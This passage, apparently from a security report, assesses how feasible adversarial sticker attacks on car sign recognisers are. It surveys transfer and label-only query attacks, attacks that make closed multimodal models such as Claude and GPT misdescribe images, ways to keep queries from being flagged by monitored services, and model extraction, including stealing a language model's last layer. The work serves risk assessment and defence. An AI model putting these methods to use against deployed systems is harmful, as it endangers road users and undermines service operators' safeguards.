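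Success depends heavily on both the substitute model and the size of the permitted change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that, with a limit of 16 levels, a plain step-by-step attack fooled other ordinary networks 6.2 percent of the time when built on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 78.5 percent of the time when built on a hardened Swin network. When the limit was lowered to 4 levels, the success rate of even the best of seven attacks built on the ResNet-50 fell from 71.9 to 14.3 percent. Changes of 16 levels can damage the picture enough to confuse any network, so success at that limit is weaker evidence of a shared flaw.

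Someone rating a sticker attack cannot simply adopt the lower figure. A limit of 4 levels is meant to keep a change invisible to people, while a sticker is in plain view and only has to look like dirt or graffiti. The stricter tests are a better measure of what two networks have in common, but the looser ones may be closer to what an attacker can do at the roadside.

Hardening makes it more useful to keep the weights secret. Among four hardened classifiers at 4 levels, the plain attack succeeded on average 30 percent of the time with the target's own weights, but only 6 percent with another hardened network as surrogate, even though the attacker already knew which type of defence the target used. The derivation from gradients suggests this result, because a less sensitive target leaves less room for error in the attack's direction.

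Hiding only a filter in front of the network is much less effective. The same study tested purifiers, which try to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. An attack computed through one purifier succeeded against others 80.4 percent of the time, even at 4 levels. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, so the result applies to a maker that uses a public network and keeps only its preprocessing secret.

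### Attacks on closed multimodal models

Researchers can test transfer on multimodal models, which accept images as well as text and have some of the most closely guarded weights in the industry. The attacker alters a picture so that the model describes something else of the attacker's choosing. This is a targeted attack, the type that transferred poorly in 2016.

Attacks built on a substitute model now work fairly well on hidden ones. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7 percent against five closed models: three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The best earlier method reached about 45 percent on the same 1,000 pairs of pictures. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive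 Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2 percent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 percent on the newer Claude 4.7, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples that worked on the ordinary browser versions of such models. In one, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a picture of a panda as a dog.

These percentages depend on the threshold for success. Researchers score how closely the model's description matches the chosen picture and count scores above the threshold as successes. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, at a strict threshold of 0.9, its attack succeeded on only 3 to 5 percent of pictures for the GPT and Gemini models and 12 to 15 percent for the Claude models. An attacker can often push a hidden model's description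 towards a chosen subject but can seldom make it match the chosen picture exactly.

For a car, the right threshold depends on the harm. If any speed limit above 50 would make the car accelerate, a rough match is enough. The multimodal attacks show that a targeted attack can work even when the target model's weights and design are secret. However, they change image files directly, so they don't show whether the effect would survive printing, distance and weather.

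### What it helps to know about the target

An attacker without the weights may still know something about the network. Mamede and colleagues measured how many percentage points each known characteristic adds to the attack's success rate. They compared pairs of detectors that shared the characteristic with pairs that did not, holding the other recorded characteristics fixed.

| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
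|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Training data | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | +3.7 | +7.1 |

These gains are large compared with averages of 7 and 20 percent. With AutoAttack, they imply a success rate of roughly 4 percent when the surrogate has a different backbone and 26 percent when it has the same one. Which fact helps the attacker most depends on the attack, so no single fact is always the most important to protect. For CW-EOT, which is closer to how an attacker would design a sticker, pretraining and training data matter most.

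Other studies limit how far this generalises. On the cloud services, Mao and colleagues found that pretraining the surrogate raised the rate at which the services returned the surrogate's wrong label by about 2 points, but lowered the rate at which the correct label disappeared by about 2 points. They did not know how the services had trained their models, so they could not match the pretraining as Mamede and colleagues did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares an ordinary and a hardened ResNet-50. Although the two models share a backbone, the plain attack transferred only 0.4 percent of the time in one direction and 5.6 percent in the other. Knowing the target's backbone is of little use to an attacker whose surrogate was trained very differently.

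Outside image recognition, whether an attack transfers can depend more on the data than on the type of model. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, trained a decision-tree model on public records of network traffic and used it to attack language models that classify traffic as harmless or malicious. The attacks transferred even though the two types of model are very different, and neural and linear substitutes worked about as well as the trees. Results varied widely between datasets. On one, the language models were 7.2 times as vulnerable as a conventional classifier, but on another they were less vulnerable. Li's attacker knew which measurements the target used, and some of the altered records may not match traffic that someone could really send.

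The points given for a fact should also depend on how easily an attacker can do without it. Few backbones are fast enough for a car camera, and few pretrained networks are in wide use, so an attacker who does not know which ones the maker chose can prepare a surrogate for each plausible combination. In the deepfake study, six backbones and two kinds of pretraining make 12 combinations. With that many, the attacker needs time to build 12 surrogates instead of one, and a way to find out which sticker works. If the choice of backbone is restricted information, it adds 3 points and raises the sticker attack's total from 8 to 11, which is still rated high.

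Nobody can list all possible sets of training images in the same way, so a maker that has collected its own photographs has a better claim to points for them, up to the 7 for confidential information. But the attacker doesn't need the same photographs, only ones that can be used to train a surrogate on the same patterns, and the law requires traffic signs to look alike. The detectors trained on different manipulations probably differed more from one another than models trained on two makers' photographs of stop signs would. The 19 points that shared data added there may therefore overstate what an attacker would gain by stealing a carmaker's photographs.

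## Can queries replace design knowledge?

Attackers who lack a good surrogate can use a query attack, adjusting a sticker based on the camera's outputs. This scores 0 for knowledge, but it takes time and a camera to test on. Whether queries can replace knowledge of the weights depends on how much information each output gives and how many outputs the attacker can collect.

### What one query reveals

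An attacker who has the weights can calculate the whole gradient in one pass. A query to a system that returns scores gives only the confidence in each possible answer. If the confidence in "stop" falls from 0.97 to 0.95, the attacker knows the last change helped, even though the camera still reads the sign correctly.

If the system returns only a label, a change that almost works looks the same to the attacker as one that does nothing. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, consider this the more realistic case because commercial services typically return only labels. A system can still unintentionally reveal information through its response times, and some attackers work from these alone, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down.

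A physical reaction usually reveals less than a label. In the German bachelor's thesis *Einsatz von Hardware-in-the-loop Systemen zur Evaluation der IT-Sicherheit von visuellen Fahrassistenzsystemen*, Jendrny tested a commercial sign recogniser that sends a message only after it has both found and classified a sign. If it sends nothing, an attacker can't tell whether it overlooked the sign or failed to classify it. Someone watching a car from outside knows even less, because the car may be braking for a vehicle ahead or taking the speed limit from a map.

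### Estimating a gradient from scores

Score-based attackers can approximate the gradient that a white-box attacker would calculate. Let L(x) be the loss, which they work out from the returned scores. To find the effect of the i-th value in the image, they raise it by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ stands for a change to that value alone. This method, called finite differences, takes two queries per value. For a 224-by-224 colour image, with its 150,528 values, one gradient costs 301,056 queries and an attack of ten steps costs about three million. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), an early attack of this kind, reduces the cost by updating only some of the values at a time.

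A cheaper method changes all the values at once in n random directions u:

ĝ = (1/n) Σ [L(x + h·uⱼ) − L(x − h·uⱼ)] / 2h · uⱼ.

With 50 directions, a step takes 100 queries, and 100 steps take 10,000. The gradient estimate ĝ is rough, and for an image with d values its cosine with the true gradient is about √(n/d), or 0.018 here. That is still about seven times the typical cosine of a single random direction, and the attacker can compensate for the inaccuracy by taking many steps.

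Square Attack uses random search instead of a gradient. It changes the colour of a randomly placed square of the image by the largest permitted amount, sends the result to the target, and keeps the change if the scores move towards an error. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another square. Each attempt uses one query. The squares start large and shrink as the search goes on.

### Searching with labels alone

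A label-only attacker learns nothing from small changes to a correctly recognised sign, because the target's answer stays the same. These attackers therefore start from an image that the target already gets wrong and move it towards the original. Boundary Attack, the first well-known method, tries random changes that bring the image slightly closer to the original, and keeps each one only if the target still gets the image wrong.

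Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, point out that Boundary Attack wastes the rejected attempts, which also contain information about where the boundary lies. Their method, HopSkipJump, uses both outcomes. Let x be the original image, z an image on the boundary between right and wrong answers, and φ a function that is +1 if the target gets an image wrong and −1 if it gets it right. Each round has three steps:

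1. The attacker adds B small random changes to z, one at a time, and averages them with their outcomes as signs: ĝ = (1/B) Σ φ(z + δ·u_b)·u_b. The result points approximately into the region of wrong answers.
2. The attacker moves z in that direction, halving the length of the step until the target gets the new image wrong.
3. The attacker searches the line between the new image and x by repeated halving until the boundary is close enough, and starts the next round from there.

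The first step works only near the boundary, where some random changes produce a right answer and others a wrong one. Further away, every answer would be the same, so the average would give no information about direction.

*PopSkipJump* (2021) lists the settings needed to count the queries. Round t uses B = B₀√t random changes, and the halving stops when the remaining interval is d^(−3/2) of the distance to the original. With B₀ = 100 and d = 150,528, the number of values given above, ten rounds need about 2,250 queries for the directions, 260 for the halving, and a few for the step lengths. The total is about 2,500 queries for one image.

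*PopSkipJump* deals with targets whose answers vary at random, as a camera's do when light and sensor noise change between attempts. If this randomness makes 30 percent of the answers near the boundary wrong, the useful part of the average shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 of its size. The attacker then needs about six times as many queries (1/0.4²) for the same accuracy.

### Query counts from 2017 to 2026

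The original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). Later methods cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several of them against a ResNet-50 and counted the queries until the median change was reasonably small. In the first four rows, that means an overall size of 10, or about 7 of the 255 brightness levels per value on average, and in the last two, it means that no value changes by more than 8 levels. The last column counts the queries that the classifier still recognised as the class the attacker wanted to evade.

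| Attack | All queries | Queries still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump, limit per value | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS, limit per value | 328 | 244 |

RayS needs so few queries because it considers only changes that move every value up or down by the same amount, and it reverses the direction of the change for whole blocks of the image at a time. This makes it less precise, and with enough queries HopSkipJump finds smaller changes. Boundary Attack's figure of 4,555 is far below 100,000 partly because a change of this size is easier to find than a very small one, so a query count means little unless the size of the change is also reported.

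Since then, newer attacks have mostly made the changes less noticeable for the same number of queries. Khine and colleagues write that label-only attacks still require thousands of attempts, and report their own results at 5,000 queries. Their attack searches for changes to features such as texture instead of single pixels, and in targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 it made the change six times smaller than earlier methods did. Older methods are still used. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tests three label-only attacks, including RayS, which it describes as a standard benchmark.

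The differences between methods are large at a few hundred queries. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) gave each attack about 500 queries for each of 100 images. The table shows the success rate and the average largest change to any pixel value, in levels out of 255.

| Attack | What the target returns | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and Conquer | Label | 100%, 39 levels | 100%, 42 levels |
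| HopSkipJump, limit per value | Label | 100%, 92 levels | 100%, 144 levels |
| Contract and Conquer | Scores | 100%, 31 levels | 100%, 37 levels |
| Square Attack | Scores | 98%, 64 levels | 26%, 64 levels |

HopSkipJump's perfect success rate overstates its strength, because the attack starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and so always ends with one. But people would notice a change of 144 levels. Square Attack keeps its changes within a fixed limit and can fail, as it did on three quarters of the images for ViT-B.

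### What Contract and Conquer guarantees

Contract and Conquer combines queries with a surrogate. The attacker queries the target for labels on about 300 images that resemble the one under attack, and trains a small network, the surrogate, on those labels. The attacker then computes an adversarial example on the surrogate and tries it on the target. If the example fails, the attacker adds it and the target's label to the training data, retrains the surrogate, and searches a smaller region for the next example.

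Chistyakova and Pautov prove that this must succeed within a fixed number of rounds if three conditions hold:

- The surrogate gives the same answers as the target on all its training images, with a confidence margin of more than m.
- The surrogate's outputs change at a rate of at most G as the image changes.
- In every round, the attacker finds an example that fools the surrogate within the shrinking region.

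Let r be the largest change allowed at the start and q the factor by which the region shrinks. The attack then succeeds no later than the first round k for which

r·qᵏ ≤ m/G.

The proof compares two successive examples. By round k they are so close that the surrogate must produce the same output for both. The second example fools the surrogate, so the surrogate's output for the first is also wrong. But the surrogate has already learned to reproduce the target's output for the first example, so the target must have got that example wrong too, which means the attack had already succeeded.

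The theorem depends mainly on the third condition. If the target correctly resists an example, the surrogate learns the correct answer with a margin, and no image very close to that example can fool the surrogate, so the attacker cannot meet the condition in a small enough region. A target with no adversarial example within the limit therefore does not contradict the theorem, because the condition fails. Chistyakova and Pautov say that an attacker can check the conditions in practice, and they name the third as one they want to relax in later work.

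The number of rounds can also exceed the attacker's query budget. In the experiments, r was 0.125 (32 levels) and q was 0.99. If m were 0.1 and G were 10, the bound would be 252 rounds, but a budget of 500 queries leaves only 200 after the first 300 labels. The theorem therefore does not explain the success rates in the table, which are measurements. In the label-only tests, the average largest change even exceeded the 32 levels the search was meant to start with, possibly because the practical version starts from randomly shifted copies of the image.

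The guarantee applies only to one digital image at a time, and only to attacks that accept any wrong answer. It does not cover a printed sticker that has to work from many angles, and it does not show that 500 queries will defeat every secret network. The measured results matter more for a feasibility rating because they show that a few hundred labels can be enough to build a useful surrogate for a single image.

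### Starting from a transferred example

Transfer and queries also work well together in simpler ways, such as when an attacker tries a batch of transferred stickers on a donor camera. In the deepfake study by Mamede and colleagues, fewer than 100 queries would have been enough to find a working version for most pictures.

If no version works, the attacker can still use the surrogate to guide the search. Chen and colleagues describe Biased Boundary Attack, which adds a surrogate's gradient to its random proposals and so needs significantly fewer queries. A gradient estimated from n random directions has a cosine of about √(n/d) with the true gradient, where d is the number of values in the input. To reach a cosine of 0.1 on an image with 150,528 values, the attacker needs about 1,500 directions, or 3,000 queries, for each step. A surrogate whose gradient has the same cosine provides an equally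 accurate direction without any queries.

A better starting point also helps, even when a separate step produces it. Chistyakova and Pautov ran Sign-OPT on ViT-B with and without a first phase that removes unnecessary changes from the image block by block. The first phase reduced the average overall size of the change from 75 to 51 and the number of queries from 557 to 468. It barely helped the version of HopSkipJump that limits the change per value, so the benefit depends on the method.

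### The cost of querying a live service

Attackers have to query an online service to fool it, and its operator can limit how many requests a customer sends, charge for each one, close accounts and look for suspicious patterns. Limits and fees are the weakest of these obstacles when the attack targets a single image. Chen and colleagues report that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, 100,000 queries take less than an hour. If each query cost a tenth of a cent, 100,000 would cost $100, and the 1,752 that HopSkipJump uses would cost less than $2.

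Account bans cost more. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that researchers should count separately the queries that a service would flag. A filter for forbidden images, for example, takes no action if someone uploads a harmless picture but may suspend an account that repeatedly uploads forbidden ones. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number that the filter catches, c₀ the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the extra cost of being caught. From the published rules of two social networks, they estimate that being caught costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query. In their tests on ResNet-50, at least half of each attack's queries would have been caught.

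Attackers can reduce the number of queries the filter catches by making more queries overall. Repeated halving locates the boundary on a line to within a thousandth of the line's length in about ten queries, but the filter catches roughly half of them. An attacker who starts at the harmless end and moves forward in small steps has only one query caught, but may need 1,000 queries. Moving in large steps first and then in small ones takes at most about 63 queries, of which the filter catches two.

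Making more queries in total so that fewer are flagged is worthwhile for some attacks. A cautious version of RayS needed between 103 and 181 flagged queries on three tasks, less than half as many as the original, while the total number of queries grew by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. For attacks that minimise the overall size of the change, such as HopSkipJump, the total grew by a factor of at least 350, and Debenedetti and colleagues consider these attacks likely impractical against a monitored system. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) has since adapted label-only attacks to any relative weighting of flagged queries and total queries, so an attacker no longer has to either ignore flagged queries or minimise them regardless of the total.

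Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial filter for sexual content. For a typical image, the original version needed 225 queries, 172 of which would have been flagged, and the cautious version needed 311, with 79 flagged. Both needed changes of about 32 levels, four times the limit used on the research models. One likely reason is that the service accepts only ordinary images, whose values can change only in whole levels, while research attacks often rely on much finer steps.

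Operators can also watch for long series of nearly identical images, which most query attacks produce. The cautious attacks do not help the attacker avoid this detection, since they reduce flagged queries by sending more queries overall. Transfer attacks avoid all these problems if the attacker never tests the image on the service, but then the attacker does not know whether the image works until the actual attack.

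### Querying a purchased unit

A carmaker has far less control over queries than an online service does. An attacker with a donor unit can query it at home and take only the finished sticker to the road. The carmaker has no account to close, and failed tests alert no one. If the victim's car runs the same software, the result should carry over, apart from the effects of differences in mounting, lighting and the camera.

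Jendrny's experiments, carried out with Germany's federal cybersecurity office, used such a test bench. The commercial recogniser faced a screen on which a computer displayed road scenes with speed-limit signs. A laboratory power supply ran the device, a signal generator simulated the speed of the car, and the computer read the recognised signs from the device's network connection. If no message arrived within two seconds, Jendrny counted the sign as misread. The recogniser read 70 of 72 unaltered signs correctly.

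Jendrny then displayed 3,600 altered signs to the recogniser, which would take at most two hours at two seconds each. Jendrny also copied four of the attacks onto real signs, using 13 small black and white stickers on each sign to cover about 1 percent of its surface. The commercial device recognised none of the four altered signs but recognised the unaltered control sign each time.

These were transfer attacks, because Jendrny computed all the changes on five other networks and did not adjust them based on the recogniser's outputs. Jendrny used the bench to select the attacks that worked. But a computer that can display 3,600 signs and record the outputs could also run a query attack. Even selection alone was enough to find stickers that hid real signs from the device in the laboratory.

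A person with only a car and a road can do the same thing much more slowly. They have to attach the sticker, drive past the sign, look at the dashboard, and return. Most of the cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested keep signs in memory, so the attacker cannot change the sticker while the car waits in front of the sign. The next table assumes five minutes per drive and eight hours of driving a day, and applies query counts from image research to both settings. The numbers in brackets are the ISO/SAE 21434 points for elapsed time if the search were the only work.

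| Queries | On a bench, 2 seconds each | On the road, 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 328 (RayS) | 11 minutes (0) | 3.4 days (1) |
| 1,752 (HopSkipJump) | 58 minutes (0) | 18 days (4) |
| 5,000 (budget of Khine and colleagues) | 2.8 hours (0) | 52 days (17) |
| 100,000 (early Boundary Attack) | 2.3 days (1) | 2.9 years (19) |

Real query counts could be higher, because camera noise makes answers less reliable and a sticker has to work from several distances, so each candidate may need more than one test. They could also be lower, because the attacker does not have to search through 150,000 values. If a handful of patches differ only in position, size and shade, 20 numbers may be enough to describe them, and an attacker who can see scores could then estimate the gradient with 40 queries, using finite differences.

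Road tests also have an advantage over bench tests because they include everything between the camera and the brakes, such as the car's memory for signs and its comparison with map data. A sticker that fools the isolated camera may still fail in the car, so the more important test is whether it makes the car ignore a stop sign on a private road.

### Measured times for intrusion detectors

The most direct measurements of time in a vehicle setting concern a different target. Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, in *Towards the Responsible/Trustworthy AI in Multi-Domain Operations for Cyber Social Security*, ran ZOO against three detectors that classify messages on a car's internal network as normal or malicious. All three combine many decision trees. The team estimated how long it would take to alter 92,270 messages so that the detector misclassifies them, and repeated the estimates in *Leveraging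 Trustworthy AI for Automotive Security in Multi-Domain Operations*:

| Detector | Trees or training rounds | Estimated time | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 81 | 31 hours | 1.2 seconds |
| Extreme gradient boosting | 80 | 9 hours | 0.35 seconds |
| Gradient boosting | 80 | 2 hours | 0.08 seconds |

The team extrapolated each figure from about five minutes of computation on an ordinary desktop computer. They ran the detectors on the same machine, so the times exclude any delay on a car's network. The team did not report the number of queries. The estimates also assume that the attacker has broken into a control unit and can read the detector's output. ZOO needs confidence scores, so an attacker who sees only whether an alarm goes off would have to use a slower method.

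Barletta and colleagues suggest using more trees as a defence, since each tree adds about 20 minutes to an attack on the random forest. This makes little difference to a feasibility rating. By their formula, an attack on a forest of 20 trees takes about nine hours, which scores 0 for elapsed time, and an attack on one of 81 trees takes about 30 hours, which scores 1. An attacker who needs only a few hundred altered messages would finish within minutes against either forest.

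They also compare the 31-hour attack time with the time defenders need to retrain the detector on altered messages, at most about 11 minutes, and describe the difference in terms of the attacker's "window of opportunity". In ISO/SAE 21434, that term refers to access. If the attacker prepares the messages on a copy of the detector, the 31 hours count only as elapsed time. If they have to send every query through the victim's car, they also need to stay connected for 31 hours without raising an alarm, which adds points for window of opportunity.

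### Where the cost belongs in the score

The costs of a query attack fit into the existing factors:

| What the attacker has to do | Factor |
|---|---|
| Build the bench, run the search, wait out rate limits | Elapsed time |
| Adapt a published search method to the camera | Specialist expertise |
| Reach the live target, avoid bans and alarms | Window of opportunity |
| Obtain a camera, a screen and a network adapter | Equipment |
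| Use undisclosed documents from the maker | Knowledge of the item |

Elapsed time includes preparation as well as the search, and on a fast bench the preparation will probably take much longer than the queries. Jendrny could use a connection to the recogniser that an earlier project had worked out, while an outsider might spend weeks working one out.

Suppose an expert needs up to a month to build the bench and find a sticker, uses specialised equipment, and has easy access to the road sign. An analyst who has scored all this may still feel that the network's secrecy should count for something, and add 11 points because the weights are strictly confidential:

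| Factor | Cost counted once | Secrecy added |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 |
| Specialist expertise | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Sum and rating | 15, medium | 26, very low |
| Risk value if the harm is severe | 4 | 2 |

The second column counts the same obstacle twice. Secrecy makes the attack harder because an attacker without the weights needs the month of work and the bench, but the analyst has already scored both. The extra 11 points are for stealing a file that this attacker never uses. They lower the risk value from 4 to 2, below the usual threshold for action.

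Ud din and Ahmed avoid this mistake in their lane-keeping example by counting the attacker's need to record traffic beforehand towards the window of opportunity rather than knowledge.

An analyst can still add points for knowledge if a query attack depends on information that only the maker can provide. For example, the recogniser may report its results in an undocumented message format. If the attacker needs a restricted document to read it, the analyst adds 3 points, which brings the total to 18, still medium. If the attacker can decode the format by watching the messages, the analyst counts that work under elapsed time and expertise instead. The analyst should score only the method that takes less effort.

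The choice of equipment level can matter more than this. Breier and Hou rate debug probes, which engineers use to read data from a chip, as standard equipment. An analyst who rates a screen, a laboratory power supply and a network adapter the same way would give 0 points for equipment instead of 4. The total would fall from 15 to 11, and the attack would rate high.

Ignoring the time queries take distorts the rating in the other direction. An expert without a test bench might test stickers by driving past them, with standard equipment and easy access to a sign. If 1,752 drives are enough, the search takes 18 days and the attack scores 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11, which means high feasibility. If it takes 5,000 drives, elapsed time rises to 17 points and the total to 24, which means low feasibility. An analyst who sets knowledge to 0 therefore has to estimate the number of queries and the time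 each one takes, and check whether the attacker could buy a camera and avoid the drives.

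## Do model details stay secret?

An analyst who adds points for secret weights or thresholds is predicting that they will stay secret for as long as the cars are on the road, which is often more than ten years. The smart-card rules set the level by how well the developer protects the information, but a carmaker does not control everywhere its information ends up. An attacker may learn about a sign recogniser from its outputs, a second-hand camera, the public models and data used to build it, or someone who worked on it.

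### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can recover a simple model completely by querying it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this on the services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained there themselves as targets. One type was logistic regression, which turns an input x into a confidence

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

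where the weights w and the offset β are secret. Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, so each confidence supplies one linear equation. An input of d numbers leaves d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries are very likely to be enough to solve for them. Copying a digit recogniser on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Decision trees need a different method, and the larger of two on BigML took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When the team used only labels, the copies still agreed on more than 99 percent of inputs, but some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

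Deep networks are much harder to recover exactly. Most methods rely on a common type of neuron that outputs either zero or its unchanged input. The network's output changes linearly until one of these neurons switches between the two. An attacker who sees only labels can follow the boundary between two labels and look for bends, which show where a neuron switches. Several bends from the same neuron reveal the direction of its weights, and the attacker works through the network layer by layer.

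Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, were the first to do this from start to finish on trained deep networks using only labels. Their copies agreed with the originals on over 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and classified small pictures of digits or clothing. The smaller networks have about 13,500 parameters when the images are 28 by 28 pixels, whereas ResNet-18 has about 11 million. They also assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and can send the network any numbers, at high precision.

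Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, removed the need to know the architecture in advance. Each neuron in a convolutional layer is connected to only a small patch of the layer's input, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. An attacker can work out the layer's structure from the size of the patches and the distance between neighbouring ones. Liu and colleagues recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, but these were only about as large as LeNet-5, a digit recogniser from the 1990s. For one network, recovering all the parameters took about 1.5 million queries, including about 214,000 to recover the architecture. On a test bench that takes two seconds per query, the full attack would take about 34 days, including about 5 for the architecture.

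A real camera would make this attack much harder. The query counts are for an attacker who sees raw scores and can make tiny, exact changes to the input. A screen can display only whole brightness levels, and the camera adds noise.

Results also get worse on harder tasks. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt two networks that sort photographs into ten classes. Even with gradients, internal activations and some of the true weights, none of which an outsider would have, their copies agreed with the originals on only 56 and 58 percent of inputs. They also point out that labels can never determine the weights uniquely. For example, doubling everything that feeds into a neuron and halving the weights leading out of it leaves every answer unchanged.

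Exact recovery is therefore not yet a realistic way to get a sign recogniser's weights, but the attacker can manage with a surrogate, an approximate copy trained on the target's outputs. *Caliber* (2026) describes a version of this attack in which the attacker knows the task but not the architecture or the training data.

### Stealing one layer of a language model

An attacker can sometimes recover part of a very large model exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models. A language model turns a prompt p into a list of h internal numbers, g(p). Its last layer, a matrix W, converts these into l scores, one for each word or word fragment that could come next:

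z = W · g(p).

Because l can be around 100,000 while h is only a few thousand, all the score lists lie in a space of h dimensions. The attacker sends more than h random prompts and counts how many of the resulting lists are linearly independent, which gives h, the width of the model. A standard matrix decomposition of the same lists then gives W · G, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix.

OpenAI's interface returned only the five highest log-probabilities, but it let customers raise the scores of chosen words. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the full lists of log-probabilities by raising the scores of four words at a time and comparing them with the same fifth word.

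| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. The attack did not recover any other layer, and the matrix G remained unknown. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered.

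The method would not work on a typical sign recogniser, because it requires more outputs than internal features. A recogniser with 512 internal features might distinguish only 43 kinds of sign, and its score lists would then span at most 43 dimensions, however many features it had.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Measurements by Carlini and colleagues suggest how much such changes help. Their best attack needed 0.25 queries per score if the interface returned log-probabilities and 3.7 if it did not, about 15 times as many. Stopping the attack altogether requires changes beyond hiding log-probabilities, such as no longer letting customers adjust scores.

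### Copying on an industrial scale

Since then, providers have been more concerned about distillation, in which rivals copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* and dated the copying back to at least late 2024. That same month, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that an operation had extracted its models' hidden reasoning without breaking encryption or getting into a database.

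Providers struggle to stop attackers from copying a model through queries because each query looks ordinary. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore recommends looking for patterns across many requests. Such defences may work well. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data copiers collected by about 90 to 99 percent, but this is the company's own estimate, and copiers may adapt.

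A carmaker never sees the queries that someone sends to a purchased camera, so it can only limit what each answer reveals, for instance by leaving out confidence scores.

### Reading a model out of a device

A phone app or car camera that works offline has to store its neural network on the device. The maker can encrypt the model file, but the device must decrypt it before use, so an attacker who controls the processor may be able to copy the weights from memory.

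Breaking into vehicle electronics often takes less effort than their makers might hope. Breier and Hou compared ten published attacks on automotive components, including these five:

| Year | Component | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Control units for keyless entry | Read the firmware with standard programming tools | Master keys shared by one group's cars |
| 2018 | Instrument cluster | Disturbed the supply voltage during an access check | Complete firmware after about three days and 300,000 attempts |
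| 2020 | Control unit made in 2019 | Disturbed a password check with an electromagnetic pulse | Access under conditions similar to a garage workbench |
| 2023 | Gateways from two manufacturers | Disturbed the check on a software update | Own code running, firmware and secrets extracted |
| 2025 | Central computer of an electric car | Used voltage and electromagnetic disturbances | All three subsystems compromised |

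According to Breier and Hou, tools for disturbing the voltage start at tens of dollars, and tools for electromagnetic pulses at a few hundred. In seven of the ten studies, the attackers went through a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. Only four included an attack on a cryptographic calculation.

None of the ten attacks targeted a neural network, but anyone who copies the complete firmware also gets any weights stored in it. If the maker keeps the weights in a separate encrypted memory, the attacker faces another obstacle. Breier and Hou also cite work in which researchers recovered model parameters from side channels, such as a chip's power consumption, and from deliberately induced faults. Their list includes only published successes, so it can't be used to estimate how often protection holds.

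Their example scores suggest how much the read-out adds to an attack. With a donor unit, reading memory through an open debug port scores 4 points for the first attacker and 3 for someone repeating it. Defeating an access check with a voltage disturbance scores 14 for the first attacker, which is medium feasibility, and 8 for someone repeating it, which is high. For weights, even 8 points may be too many, because once one person posts the file online, other attackers don't need to extract it from a camera.

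### Building on public models

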